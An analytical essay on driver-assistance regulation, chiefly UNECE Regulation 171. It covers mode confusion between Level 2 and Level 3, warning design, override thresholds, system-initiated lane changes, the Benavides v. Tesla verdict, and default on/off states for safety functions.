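Some cars can drive without supervision in a traffic jam but need constant supervision at higher speeds. UNECE's Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping systems, describes the activated system as being "in primary control of the vehicle", whereas a DCAS is never in primary control. A driver who mistakes Level 3 for Level 2 will watch the road unnecessarily, but one who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 may be reading when a stationary lorry appears.

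Paragraph 5.5.4.1.7 requires the overall status display of a DCAS to be unambiguously distinguishable from that of any automated driving system in the car. Two shades of the same colour would distinguish them poorly, particularly in sunlight or for someone with poor colour vision. Different wording, positions and symbols would make the difference clearer.

If Level 2 always requires hands on the wheel, drivers can partly tell it from Level 3 by what their hands are doing. A hands-off DCAS removes this cue, one of the clearest physical differences, because drivers sit in the same posture and the car steers at both levels. The 01 series requires the car to show clearly whether it is withholding hands-on requests, and forbids a display that actively encourages drivers to let go. Because "hands off" could be true at either level, the display also has to make clear that drivers must keep their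 eyes on the road.

The riskiest moment is probably the change from Level 3 to Level 2, for example when a traffic jam clears. Under Regulation 171, only a deliberate action by the driver can turn a DCAS from off to on, so the vehicle cannot hand over automatically to a DCAS that is off. It is less clear whether it can do so when the DCAS is in stand-by. The manufacturer has to describe transitions between systems in detail to the approval authority, and an assessor should ask for that description. UNECE lists "ADS to DCAS transitions" among the topics for its work on automated driving systems (ADS), so the subject still needs discussion.

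### Evidence from drivers

On-road research confirms that drivers lose track of the mode. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, researchers recorded the conversations of groups riding in a Tesla Model X. In 17 conversations, eight of about 18 groups discussed problems with the automation's design, including confusion over whether Autopilot was on. When the experimenter told one driver to turn it back on, the driver replied, "I thought it was on," and then worked out that they had switched it off themselves.

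The 17 conversations covered several kinds of problem, so they can't show how often mode errors occur. They may also leave out drivers who never realized they were confused or didn't mention it. The researchers believed that passengers, who are common in cars, made matters worse by distracting the driver. They cite three earlier Tesla studies that found the same confusion. In one, Endsley attributed it to a lack of noticeable audible warnings. In another, Banks and colleagues suggested that Autopilot's status directs attention outside the car, away from the controls inside.

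In a 2019 study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety showed 80 people videos of a Mercedes-Benz E-Class instrument panel in use, after giving half of them a short lesson on the symbols. Most of those without the lesson struggled to recognise when lane centring was inactive. Many of those who had the lesson did recognise this, but often could not explain why the function was temporarily inactive. The participants had nothing to do but watch the screen, so drivers would probably notice less, although they can also feel the steering.

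Drivers can miss a visual display if they are looking elsewhere. In *Adaptive automation*, participants in a simulator had to change a CD, a task chosen to resemble texting or searching in a bag. In two of the test conditions, the automation switched itself on and off around the distraction, and a status bar in the middle of the dashboard showed whether it was on. Changing the CD and checking the status bar both required visual attention, and the researchers acknowledged that distracted drivers had difficulty knowing whether the car had taken control.

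Signals that use several senses can help drivers tell whether the automation is active. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) compared a basic visual display with an interface that indicated the limits of the automation through several senses. Participants drove three sessions in a simulator with partial automation, which was suspended unexpectedly in different situations. The researchers recorded their driving and eye movements and asked about trust and workload. The multimodal interface improved mode awareness, prompted a suitable level of attention and increased trust, but its effects depended on the context. Greater trust is a benefit only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Because the effects vary with context, a manufacturer that tests its signals only on a clear motorway has little basis for claims about how well they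 work at a busy junction.

A display can also show what the car detects. *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results* (2021) reports a simulator experiment in which 18 participants saw, in real time, what a Level 2 system's image recognition had identified. The display improved their understanding of the system and reminded them of potential risks. It could help a driver notice that the system has failed to detect a pedestrian, but only if the driver looks away from the road to compare it with the screen.

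The simulator in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) took a simpler approach, rating the car's perception of its surroundings as excellent, medium or poor. It also displayed the road type, speed limit, upcoming events and the availability of automated driving, and used lights, sounds and a voice. The study examined attention, not mode errors, so it doesn't show whether a "medium" rating helps drivers. They would need to know what to do differently at "medium", and it is hard to say what that would be when they must supervise the system constantly anyway.

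Together, the experiments support adding a sound or vibration when assistance stops. They provide much weaker evidence about how often mode errors happen over months of ordinary driving, when drivers are used to the system and no researcher is in the car asking them questions.

### Too few signals or too many

The usual advice is to use visual displays for information that can wait and sounds for urgent alerts, according to research summarised in *Beyond the Dashboard* (2024). The loss of steering assistance is hard to classify this way because it may cause no trouble for several seconds on a straight, empty road, but the driver still has to take over at once.

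If the car chimes every time assistance stops or resumes, the driver may stop listening. For example, if patchy lane markings interrupt the steering 20 times in an hour, the car will chime 40 times, or once every 90 seconds on average. After a week, the driver may ignore the chime even when it matters. This effect, known as alarm fatigue, can also lead people to stop using a useful function.

Reducing how often the system switches between active and stand-by would be a better start than removing the sound, which would not solve the problem. The regulation already requires strategies to avoid rapid switching. The system could wait until it has detected clear markings for several seconds before resuming. On a road where it keeps failing, it could stay off and give the reason.

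When steering assistance stops, the system should alert the driver with a sound or vibration, because missing the change may cause a crash. A visual signal is usually enough when assistance resumes, as long as the driver can comfortably keep steering. Stating the reason for a takeover may also help, in a short message such as "No lane markings: steer". *Driving Towards Inclusion* reports that drivers took over well, with less perceived workload, when the interface gave both the status and the reason for the takeover.

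UNECE requires the system to rank simultaneous messages by urgency, with safety-relevant ones first. It also lets drivers permanently silence the signal for a change in the speed limit. The driver information rules contain no similar permission for status information, which seems right, although if a manufacturer shows the status only with a symbol, no driver will hear a signal for it.

Drivers have to look away from the road to read the dashboard. The original text does not count the instrument panel as relevant to driving when the system checks the driver's attention, and the draft change to the 01 series would limit dashboard glances to three seconds. A status message that takes longer than that to understand would be unsuitable even if it were accurate. A head-up display or a light on the steering wheel would keep the information closer to the driver's line of sight.

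### Whether a common symbol set would help

Manufacturers currently use different signals for similar purposes. A University of Leeds report on the attentiveness of people who use driver assistance shows a Cadillac with an LED strip that indicates the system's status and flashes red as a warning. A Tesla flashes its central display blue to warn the driver. *Keep Calm and Relax* (2024), a review of interfaces for automated vehicles, includes a research prototype that uses blue, orange and red lights to show whether automation is available or engaged. A driver used to blue as a normal status colour could misread a blue warning in another car as reassurance.

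In the introduction to Regulation 171, UNECE calls for a uniform standard, perhaps from ISO, for the interface, modes, messages, signals and ways of overriding a DCAS. The standard would supplement the regulation so that drivers could switch safely between manufacturers' systems. People who rent or share cars would benefit most, because they have little time to learn new symbols and may never see the manual.

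The argument against a standard is that it could lock in a mediocre design before anyone has found a good one. None of the experiments above compared a shared symbol set with manufacturers' own designs, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured. A shared symbol can also hide differences in behaviour. If the function resumes by itself in one car but needs another button press in a second car, showing the same grey wheel in both makes confusion more likely.

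It would therefore make sense to standardise the systems' behaviour before choosing the symbols, especially what ends assistance and whether it resumes without the driver's action. A small set of symbols for off, waiting, steering, controlling speed and "you must watch the road" would cover most of the cases here, and manufacturers could still compete on how well their systems drive.

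## Overriding the system while it is on

A driver has to be able to correct the car while the system is steering. Driver override is a temporary intervention through the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission that takes priority over the system. The original 2024 text of UNECE Regulation 171 allows the system to stay active during an override, provided that it gives priority to the driver's input. If the driver instead deactivates the system or a feature, it gives no assistance until the driver switches it on again.

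When a driver steers around a pothole and then relaxes their hold on the wheel, lane centring resumes and steers the car back to the middle of the lane. This is convenient on a clear road, but if the driver moved over to pass a cyclist and relaxes too early, it steers the car towards the cyclist. A system that switched off whenever the driver touched the wheel would avoid this, but the driver would lose steering assistance many times on a trip, often without noticing.

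### The rules for each control

Paragraph 5.5.3.4 covers the brake, accelerator and steering separately. The table compares the original text with the 01 series of amendments, which BOE, Spain's official gazette, reproduces in Spanish.

| What the driver does | Original 2024 text | 01 series |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brakes harder than the system | Overrides speed control, which resumes only after a separate action by the driver | The same, except that speed control may resume by itself after lighter braking |
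| Holds the car at a standstill with any brake | Overrides speed control | The same |
| Accelerates harder than the system | Overrides speed control, which then resumes | The same |
| Steers | Overrides steering assistance with a force of no more than 50 N | The same, and usually ends any manoeuvre in progress |

Under the 01 series' exception for lighter braking, the system may resume speed control by itself if the driver's braking cut the speed by no more than 30 km/h in two seconds. That is an average deceleration of about 4.2 m/s², harder than most everyday braking, so the exception probably covers most uses of the brake pedal. This differs from ordinary cruise control, where many drivers have learned that touching the brake cancels the function.

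For example, a driver travelling at 80 km/h sees a child near the kerb and slows to 60 km/h over two seconds. Under the original text, the driver controls the speed until they ask for assistance again. Under the 01 series, the car may start accelerating back towards 80 km/h once the driver releases the brake. It has to accelerate gradually and controllably, but this could still surprise a driver who expects the brake to cancel the function. Even after harder braking, the 01 series lets the system control speed to avoid getting too close to other road users.

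When the driver releases the accelerator, the system must resume controlling the speed based on the current maximum speed, which comes from either the driver's setting or the speed limit the system has determined. A driver who accelerates to pass a lorry will therefore feel the car slow down afterwards.

A driver can also accelerate past the speed at which the system may assist, because UNECE bars assistance above the country's highest speed limit. The manufacturer must then keep the end of assistance controllable, for instance by not withdrawing steering support while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Under the 01 series, a driver who accelerates to a system boundary during hands-off driving must get a request to hold the wheel or an alert to take over the steering. If the car can limit its acceleration to stay within the boundary, the driver must be able to override that limit too.

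The definition of driver override includes the transmission, but paragraph 5.5.3.4 has no rule for it. An assessor should check what happens when a driver selects neutral while the system is active, since a frightened driver might well try it.

### How hard 50 newtons is

A force of 50 N is roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag of potatoes. Torque, the turning effect of a force, is the force multiplied by its distance from the centre of the wheel. For a typical steering wheel with a radius of 0.19 m:

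50 N × 0.19 m = 9.5 N·m

The force limit corresponds to a torque of 9 N·m for a steering wheel with a radius of 0.18 m and 10 N·m for one with a radius of 0.20 m, so an assessor who measures torque has to convert the limit using the wheel radius of the car under test.

Steering a car with power assistance at motorway speed normally takes only a few newton metres, so a driver who needs the full 50 N (9.5 N·m) will feel resistance. Most people can push that hard, especially with both hands, but a driver holding a spoke 0.10 m from the centre needs 95 N to produce the same torque.

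The paragraph sets a maximum override force of 50 N but no minimum. If the steering gives way too easily, a knee or a heavy hand can override it by accident, and the driver may not realise that the assistance has paused. UNECE lets the system tolerate small corrections, such as steering around a pothole, without treating them as a full override. The manufacturer has to choose a threshold low enough for the driver to override the steering without a struggle, but high enough to avoid overrides the driver doesn't notice.

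### Whether the driver can react in time

Regulation 171 also requires a design that lets drivers control the system's actions, given their reaction time. Even if the steering wheel is easy to turn, the car could leave its lane before the driver can turn it. The requirement covers failures, system boundaries and the moment the system switches off.

The regulation's steering limits do not ensure this by themselves. For lane keeping in cars, the original text normally caps sideways acceleration at 3 m/s² and its rate of increase, averaged over half a second, at 5 m/s³. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m on each side. If the system mistakes a line of tar for a lane marking on a straight road and steers left, the car can reach the real lane marking about one second after it starts to steer, without exceeding either cap.

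A driver already holding the wheel might stop the movement, but one who first has to notice it and reach for the wheel probably would not. The manufacturer may need a much lower limit on straight roads, or some other way to slow the drift. For hands-off driving, the 01 series requires the system to request hands on the wheel at least five seconds before a boundary where they are needed. If the system cannot detect the situation that early, the manufacturer must show the approval authority that the situation is controllable.

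Other road users also have to react to what the car does. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes extending the standard's controllability rating to include "predictability", meaning how well people outside the car can anticipate what it will do. The proposal is aimed at Levels 4 and 5, but it also suits Level 2 lane changes, because the driver behind may have to brake. Regulation 171 already requires manoeuvres to be predictable and manageable for other road users.

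### Three seconds' notice at 130 km/h

When a system starts a lane change by itself, the driver has to notice the announcement, decide whether the manoeuvre is safe, and stop it if it is not. Under the original text, the system should give at least three seconds' notice "where possible". At 130 km/h, a car travels about 108 metres in that time.

Suppose an alert driver takes one second to notice and understand the message, another to check the mirror and decide, and half a second to act. Many drivers would be slower.

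| Step | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice and understand the message | 1.0 s | 36 m |
| Check the mirror and decide | 1.0 s | 36 m |
| Cancel or steer | 0.5 s | 18 m |
| Time left over | 0.5 s | 18 m |

A driver who spends the first second looking at a passenger has already used up the half-second margin. The original text doesn't require the car to prompt the driver to look back at the road until their eyes have been off it for five seconds, so a purely visual message could appear and disappear during a single glance away.

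The driver can still override the lane change after it begins. But a late override means steering back at speed, possibly with another vehicle alongside, and it may surprise the driver behind, who has just made room.

The three-second limit for notifying the driver is no longer current, because UNECE has since adopted a supplement that removes references to system-initiated manoeuvres from the original text, to reduce the risk of misinterpretation. The 01 series permits these manoeuvres and requires the system to aim to give the driver enough notice to understand both the manoeuvre and the traffic, given the manoeuvre's complexity and the number of other road users present. The system must also announce the start of a lane change by sound or vibration, unless it has determined that the driver saw the visual message. The notice may be shorter if a collision is imminent.

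That is a better principle than a fixed number, since three seconds may be more than enough on an empty road and far too little in dense traffic. It is also harder to enforce, and the manufacturer should have to show how it arrived at its figure. For the benefit of other road users, the 01 series still normally requires the car to signal a lane change for at least three seconds before its front tyre crosses the lane marking.

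### Lane changes on a real motorway

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, has studied vehicle controllability and driver reactiveness. The JRC and the Commission presented the results to the drafting group in July 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' list of documents on the regulation.

The JRC has also tested assisted lane changes in live traffic. For *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025), Mattas, Vass and colleagues drove six cars with advanced Level 2 systems on Interstate 24 near Nashville in autumn 2024. They chose the United States because its market already had systems resembling the most complex ones that UN regulators were considering. Five of the six systems could change lanes there. One could suggest a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it, and another could start one without confirmation.

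The researchers identified 692 lane changes, including manual ones. Each system moved the car sideways consistently, and most did so more gently than the human drivers. The exception was the car that asked for confirmation, which completed the manoeuvre in around five seconds. Neither the drivers nor the passengers reported discomfort with this. In the car that could start a lane change unprompted, long manoeuvres were more common among the changes the system initiated than among those the driver requested. Mattas and colleagues thought this was to be expected, because the developer should give the driver time to realise what the car is doing.

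In a few cases, the driver took back the steering partway through a lane change. The researchers saw no safety reason for this in the videos and suspected impatience. These interrupted lane changes lasted longer, possibly because of the shift in control. These cases show that drivers can override a lane change in progress, but not how well they would do it in an emergency.

The researchers also examined the gap to the vehicle behind in the target lane. They express the minimum gap under Regulation 171 as:

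s = (v₂ − v₁) × 1.4 s + (v₂ − v₁)² / (2 × 3 m/s²) + v₁ × 1 s

Here v₁ is the speed of the car changing lanes and v₂ is the speed of the car behind, both in metres per second. The first term allows the driver behind 1.4 seconds to react, the second allows for that driver braking at 3 m/s², and the third leaves a gap of one second. If the car changing lanes is going 100 km/h and the one behind 130 km/h, the minimum distance is about 51 metres. A driver supervising the system has to make roughly the same judgement from a glance in the mirror.

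Three of the cars provided enough data for this comparison. Their designs did not follow the UN requirements, which were not mandatory in the United States. All three made lane changes that caused the vehicle behind to slow down, and the researchers' model classed one manoeuvre as a hard challenge for the other driver. Mattas and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of over-reliance, since the supervising driver should ideally have rejected such a risky manoeuvre.

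That reading is plausible but uncertain. The vehicle behind belonged to the research team, which had placed it there to restrict the gap, so the drivers may have let the system continue to see what it would do. The comparison also covered only lane changes made manually or at the driver's request. The car that could start a lane change by itself was being used for other experiments, so the study gives no safety margins for automatically initiated lane changes, the feature regulators disagree about most.

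### The dispute over system-initiated manoeuvres

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaigning organisation, wants regulators to prohibit system-initiated lane changes at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, the ETSC's automation specialist, Mütze (2024), objects to manoeuvres that serve the driver's comfort but exempts brief emergency interventions, such as steering to a safe stop when the driver becomes unresponsive.

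Mütze's case rests partly on fairness, because the driver would answer for a collision during a manoeuvre that the driver neither made nor approved. Driving lessons teach people to drive, not to supervise a machine, and people are poor at monitoring for long periods. Mütze also argues that ordinary people can barely tell a Level 2 car that overtakes by itself from a Level 3 car that does so, although only the Level 3 system relieves the driver of the driving task.

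Mütze's other main argument is that industry representatives have claimed advantages for system-initiated lane changes without giving scientific evidence that these lane changes improve on manual driving. He adds that a Level 3 system could provide the same advantages without depending on a human supervisor.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States takes a similar position in its ratings, which require the driver to initiate or confirm every lane change. In an explanation that Mütze quotes, the institute says "we just don't know" what safeguards would keep a driver sufficiently prepared for an unprompted manoeuvre.

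The industry replies that driver monitoring will catch people who mistake assistance for automation and turn their attention to something else. Mütze answers that a camera can confirm where drivers are looking but not whether they are concentrating, and that some drivers see a hazard and still wait for the car to deal with it.

Regulators have relied mainly on the driver's continuing responsibility and on conditions for using the feature. UNECE expects a system that initiates a manoeuvre to be designed to follow national traffic rules, with the driver making up for any lapses. The 01 series adds several safeguards:

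- The system may initiate a manoeuvre only on a highway, and only while it is still enforcing hands-on requests.
- It may not start one within seven seconds of asking the driver to look at the road.
- It must have detected that the driver looked in the appropriate direction shortly beforehand.
- The driver must have time to reject the manoeuvre by an easily accessible means. The system may not then start the same one again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent.
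- At least once a month, while the car is stationary, it must ask the driver to confirm having read and understood the information material. If the car can tell its users apart, it may wait three months.

The check on where the driver looked is the best answer to ETSC because it concerns this manoeuvre rather than attention in general. A driver who has just looked in the mirror is at least in a position to object, but a glance does not prove that the driver saw the motorcycle or understood what the car was about to do.

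The 02 series weakens the first safeguard. According to ETSC, cars could initiate manoeuvres on motorways with the driver's hands off the wheel, and on all types of road with hands on. Drivers would have less time to react on motorways, and manoeuvres on other roads could involve pedestrians and junctions. GlobalAutoRegs' records show that the drafting group chair told China and Norway that each series adds new uses, but this does not address ETSC's objection.

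ETSC's case has gaps too. Much of its evidence concerns over-reliance on Level 2 systems in general, so ETSC has to infer that unprompted lane changes would worsen over-reliance. Its Level 3 alternative is little help to drivers whose cars have no such system. Drivers who confirm dozens of lane changes a day may also start doing so by reflex, which would make confirmation a weaker safeguard than it appears.

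Even so, manufacturers should have to show that a car can safely change lanes without the driver's confirmation. The driver confirms by tapping the indicator stalk, which gives the car direct evidence that the driver expects it to move. Removing that step saves very little effort, so even a small added risk should be enough reason to keep it.

Better crash data would help settle the question. ETSC's executive director, Avenoso (2026), complains in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that Europe's safety monitoring has not kept up with cars that can overtake without the driver's input. For systems that can initiate manoeuvres, the 01 series does extend crash reporting to cases where the feature was active in the seven seconds before the crash. This should capture some crashes in which the driver overrode a lane change and then lost control.

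### Benavides v. Tesla

An override can work as designed and still contribute to a death. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the speed control but left the steering assistance on. The car ran through a T-junction at about 100 km/h, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

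McGee settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. They argued that the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive and exaggerated the system's abilities. Tesla blamed McGee alone, because he was speeding, had overridden the system with the accelerator and was not watching the road. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

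On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal, so anyone relying on the case should check the appeal's status.

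The jury considered Tesla's design and warnings as a whole, so its verdict is not a ruling on the accelerator override. The facts still raise a problem for Regulation 171. Its original text allows a car to respond to the accelerator much as McGee's did, by giving priority to the pedal while continuing to steer. The rule treats pressure on the pedal as a decision to go faster, but McGee may have pressed it without deciding to, and he still believed that the car would protect him.

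Other parts of the regulation might have helped, but not reliably. The car would have had to prompt McGee to look at the road within five seconds, but at 100 km/h it could have travelled about 139 metres in that time. It would also have been required to have automatic emergency braking, but UN Regulation 152 lets a driver interrupt the braking with a positive action that indicates awareness of the danger, such as pressing the accelerator hard. A car that relies on the pedal alone cannot distinguish an aware driver from one who is searching the floor.

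Ending the steering assistance whenever the driver accelerates would make the override more obvious, but it would leave the car unsteered while a driver like McGee was looking for a phone. A safer design would keep steering, sound a warning that the car will no longer brake for obstacles, and use the driver-monitoring camera to check whether the driver is looking ahead. If the driver is looking away, the system should not treat pressure on the accelerator as proof that the driver has seen the danger.

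## Switching the system off

Deactivating a system or one of its features, unlike overriding it, ends the assistance until someone switches it on again. How easy deactivation should be depends on the function. A driver who switches off lane centring returns to ordinary steering and loses some comfort, but one who switches off emergency braking notices no difference until an emergency, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. European rules therefore keep sustained assistance off when the car starts and switch protective functions back on.

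### Sustained assistance starts switched off

Under Regulation 171, a DCAS is off at the start of each trip until the driver deliberately switches it on. UNECE's original 2024 text exempts restarts that the car performs itself, so a system that was on when the car shut off its engine at a red light can still be on when the light turns green.

The driver must be able to switch the system off at any time. If the driver switches off a single feature, it must go to off, not stand-by, so that it cannot restart by itself when the lane markings improve. The 01 series, as published in the BOE, keeps these rules and describes off as the default state at each start. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the 02 series mentions no change to them, but an assessor should confirm this in the published text.

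When the driver switches the system off, it must not automatically change to another continuous system, such as ordinary cruise control. This protects a driver who presses the off button before a motorway exit and expects the car to slow down. The ban does not cover protective functions, which should stay available.

An active DCAS may not suppress emergency braking that is switched on, but it may suppress emergency steering functions where their own regulations allow it. A car may therefore pause its emergency lane keeping while lane centring is active. Tests need to check that emergency lane keeping resumes as soon as the driver switches lane centring off, because the driver has just lost the other system that kept the car in its lane.

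Even under these rules, drivers may be mistaken about whether the system is off. UNECE requires clearly identified controls but does not say where the off switch should be. Braking interrupts only the speed control, so a frightened driver who brakes may wrongly believe that the steering assistance is off too.

It is also unclear whether a driver who has switched off emergency braking can use a DCAS. A DCAS may become active only if the car's other safety systems are "functional", which could mean that they work or that they are switched on. Under the second, stricter reading, the driver could not use lane centring without emergency braking. That restriction would be sensible, and the manufacturer should say which reading it has followed.

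### Protective functions return at every start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the General Safety Regulation, makes several protective functions compulsory. Article 7 requires cars and vans to have emergency braking and emergency lane keeping. Article 6 requires all motor vehicles to have intelligent speed assistance, which tells the driver that the vehicle is exceeding the speed limit.

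| | DCAS | Emergency braking and emergency lane keeping | Intelligent speed assistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the car starts | Off | Normal operation | Normal operation |
| Switching off | At any time | One function at a time, by a sequence of actions | Possible, with no sequence required |
| Override | The driver's input takes priority | The driver can override | The driver can still exceed the suggested speed |
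| Rule | Regulation 171, 5.5.3 (original text) | General Safety Regulation, Article 7(4) | General Safety Regulation, Article 6(2) |

The "one at a time" rule prevents a manufacturer from fitting a single button that turns off both emergency braking and lane keeping. The required sequence of actions prevents a driver from turning either system off by accidentally touching a switch. Article 7 does not specify how long the sequence must be, so one car might require only two presses while another places the setting deep in a menu.

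The functions return when the driver next uses the vehicle's master control switch, which powers up the electronics of a parked car. A driver who dislikes lane keeping would therefore have to go through the switch-off sequence after every start, which means once for a five-hour drive without stops and 60 times a day for a courier who starts a van that often.

Under a separate rule in Article 7, drivers must be able to silence audible warnings easily, and doing so must not disable anything else. This gives a driver who is bothered only by the sound a reason to leave the function on.

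UN rules follow the same pattern for lane departure warnings in heavy vehicles. UNECE has adopted common wording for systems that switch back on automatically at each engine start, with 35 parties voting in favour and none against.

### Why the defaults differ

Emergency braking is useful only if it is already on, because drivers cannot reach for a switch in the second before a collision. Lane centring can stay off until the driver wants it. It also requires the driver to supervise the steering, and drivers should not take on this task without noticing. Deliberately switching lane centring on at the start of each trip is a small but real sign that the driver has accepted the task.

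The safety evidence for having emergency braking on by default is also stronger than the evidence for adaptive cruise control. *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), which the FIA commissioned from the German engineering company MdynamiX, cites an American study in which cars with emergency braking were 43% less likely to run into the vehicle in front. Most of the studies it reviews found benefits from adaptive cruise control, but a Dutch insurer's analysis linked the feature to more crashes. MdynamiX cautions that this is a single analysis.

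Emergency lane keeping falls in between. In the same American study, cars with lane keeping assistance were 9% less likely to run off the road, but there was no significant effect on head-on crashes. A Swedish study found a reduction of about 32% in head-on and single-vehicle injury crashes. A driver who switches the function off probably loses some protection, but the amount is uncertain.

### How often drivers switch functions off

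MdynamiX and Kempten University of Applied Sciences surveyed 13,374 drivers for the FIA, mainly in Germany, Austria and Denmark. Motoring clubs distributed the questionnaire online. The table gives the main results, including the three most common reasons for switching each function off.

| | Lane keeping assistance | Adaptive cruise control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers who actively switch it off | 30.7% | 12.8% |
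| Average trust, out of 5 | 2.80 | 3.76 |
| Reason: unpleasant interventions | 54.4% | 41.3% |
| Reason: lack of reliability | 32.8% | 18.4% |
| Reason: unpleasant warnings | 27.9% | Not in the top three |
| Reason: loss of control | Not in the top three | 22.5% |

Drivers object mainly to how the system steers and much less to its warning sounds. The right to silence warnings under the General Safety Regulation therefore addresses the smaller complaint.

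The survey probably overrepresents people interested in driver assistance, because the respondents were club members who answered a questionnaire about it. MdynamiX describes them as frequent drivers with a strong affinity for technology. The survey also used "lane keeping assistance" broadly, so the answers may mix emergency lane keeping with lane centring, which the law treats in opposite ways. Half of the cars dated from 2021 or earlier, before the EU required these functions in new cars. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how drivers react to a function that switches back on at every start. Some may give up and leave it on, while others may routinely switch it off before driving.

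The survey has no figures for emergency braking or speed assistance, but an older American study covers front crash prevention. In 2017, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on nearly 1,000 cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Front crash prevention was on in about 93% of the cars that had it, compared with only about half for lane warning or lane keeping. Drivers probably leave emergency braking on because it rarely intervenes, so they seldom have a reason to turn it off.

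### What better design could change

The EU has already changed one requirement to discourage drivers from switching off lane keeping. The European Commission's *Commission implementing regulation EU 2021/646* (2021) requires only a warning at dashed lines, not a steering correction. Drivers may lawfully cross these lines, and a car can hardly tell whether a driver who does so without indicating means to. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, unnecessary corrections could lead the driver to switch the system off and lose its protection. The regulation does not require the system to work where there are no lane markings.

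This rule gives drivers somewhat less protection on each drive but makes them more likely to leave the function on. That is sensible if enough drivers would otherwise switch it off, but the recitals contain no figures on this. The rule only sets a minimum, so a manufacturer may still fit a system that steers at dashed lines.

There is little sign that newer cars have solved the problem. MdynamiX found no correlation between a car's age and its driver's satisfaction with either function. It suggests that buyers of new cars expect more, which could hide technical progress. When asked what should improve in lane keeping, 45.2% of drivers named precision and 35.3% named reliability. Satisfaction was markedly lower on country roads than on motorways, although the researchers expect lane keeping to prevent the most harm on country roads.

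Danish drivers trusted both functions more than drivers in the other countries did and switched lane keeping off less. Only 30.9% gave unpleasant interventions as a reason for switching it off, compared with 62.5% in Germany. MdynamiX points to better-informed drivers, good roads, newer and better-equipped cars, and a motoring club that promotes the technology. Almost 95% of the Danish respondents were men, and men rated the functions somewhat higher than women in every country. With so many differences, the comparison cannot show which of them affected the Danish results.

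MdynamiX recommends information campaigns, lessons in driving schools and a standard briefing for buyers. One reason is that drivers who felt very familiar with lane keeping rated it 3.49 out of 5, while those who felt unfamiliar with it rated it only 1.80. But dislike may instead cause the unfamiliarity, since people who dislike a function switch it off and never get used to it. The company also proposes a minimum range of conditions in which each function must work and a reliability test before approval. These proposals address the drivers' complaints more directly, since correcting steering that tugs at the wrong moment seems better than persuading people to tolerate it.

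### Whether a trustworthy system needs an off switch

Some people argue that an AI system is trustworthy only if its user can disable it. They reason that the driver is responsible for what the car does, and that it is unfair to hold people responsible for a machine they cannot stop. The driver may also have information that the system lacks. For example, after a car has braked three times for the same harmless bridge, the driver can predict that it will brake again, while the neural network may still classify the bridge as an obstacle.

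General AI frameworks tend to support this view, since they call for stop buttons. A DCAS can meet even the Fraunhofer catalogue's condition that a stop remains in force until someone resets it. Emergency braking in an EU car cannot, because the law requires it to switch back on at the next start. An assessor who applied the catalogue literally would therefore have to mark the car down for a legally required behaviour.

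Emergency braking shows the problem with an unlimited right to disable driver assistance systems. The driver who switches it off gets most of the convenience, while much of the risk falls on pedestrians and cyclists, who had no say in the decision. Oversight is also supposed to reduce risk, as Sterz and colleagues argue, so a driver who disables emergency braking because a warning was annoying is using a power of oversight against its purpose.

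If the driver is responsible for the car, that is a reason to provide a switch that can stop the car from doing harm, though its effect need not be permanent or its use effortless. The General Safety Regulation comes close to this by letting the driver override each intervention and disable the function for one trip. The European Union forbids deactivation altogether only for the event data recorder, which stores data around a crash. This exception is reasonable because a driver may need to stop a function that moves the car, but a recorder cannot cause a collision, and the objections to it concern privacy.

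The weak point is how long the system can stay off. A driver who switches off emergency braking because of a false alarm on the motorway may arrive in a city two hours later with it still off. The car could instead switch it back on after a set time or when entering a town, and tell the driver. Article 7 appears to allow this, because the regulation sets only the latest point at which the system must be back on.

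### When the car brakes for nothing

False braking, which the driver of the SMIRK prototype could not cancel, is the best reason for keeping both the override and the switch.

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h brakes at 6 m/s² for a shadow, and the driver behind takes 1.4 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. If the first car stops braking and holds its new speed, the gap needed to avoid a collision is the speed it lost multiplied by the reaction time:

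- If the driver cancels the braking after one second, the car has lost 6 m/s and the gap needed is 6 × 1.4 = 8.4 metres.
- If the braking lasts two seconds, the car has lost 12 m/s and the gap needed is 12 × 1.4 = 16.8 metres.

A driver following half a second behind has a gap of about 14 metres. Cancelling after one second prevents the collision, but two seconds is too late. A system that refused any override would therefore create a danger that the driver could have removed.

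One second is too short for many drivers to realise that the road is clear and press the accelerator. The off switch helps only with later events that the driver has reason to expect, for example because a workshop has replaced the windscreen and left the camera misaligned.

Requiring several steps to switch the system off protects pedestrians from a careless press, but it also keeps the driver's eyes on a menu while the car may brake again. The manufacturer can reduce this distraction by using a few physical buttons, or by offering the switch-off option on the dashboard after the driver overrides an intervention. The second solution has a less obvious risk, since a driver who wrongly overrode a justified intervention would also be offered the option.

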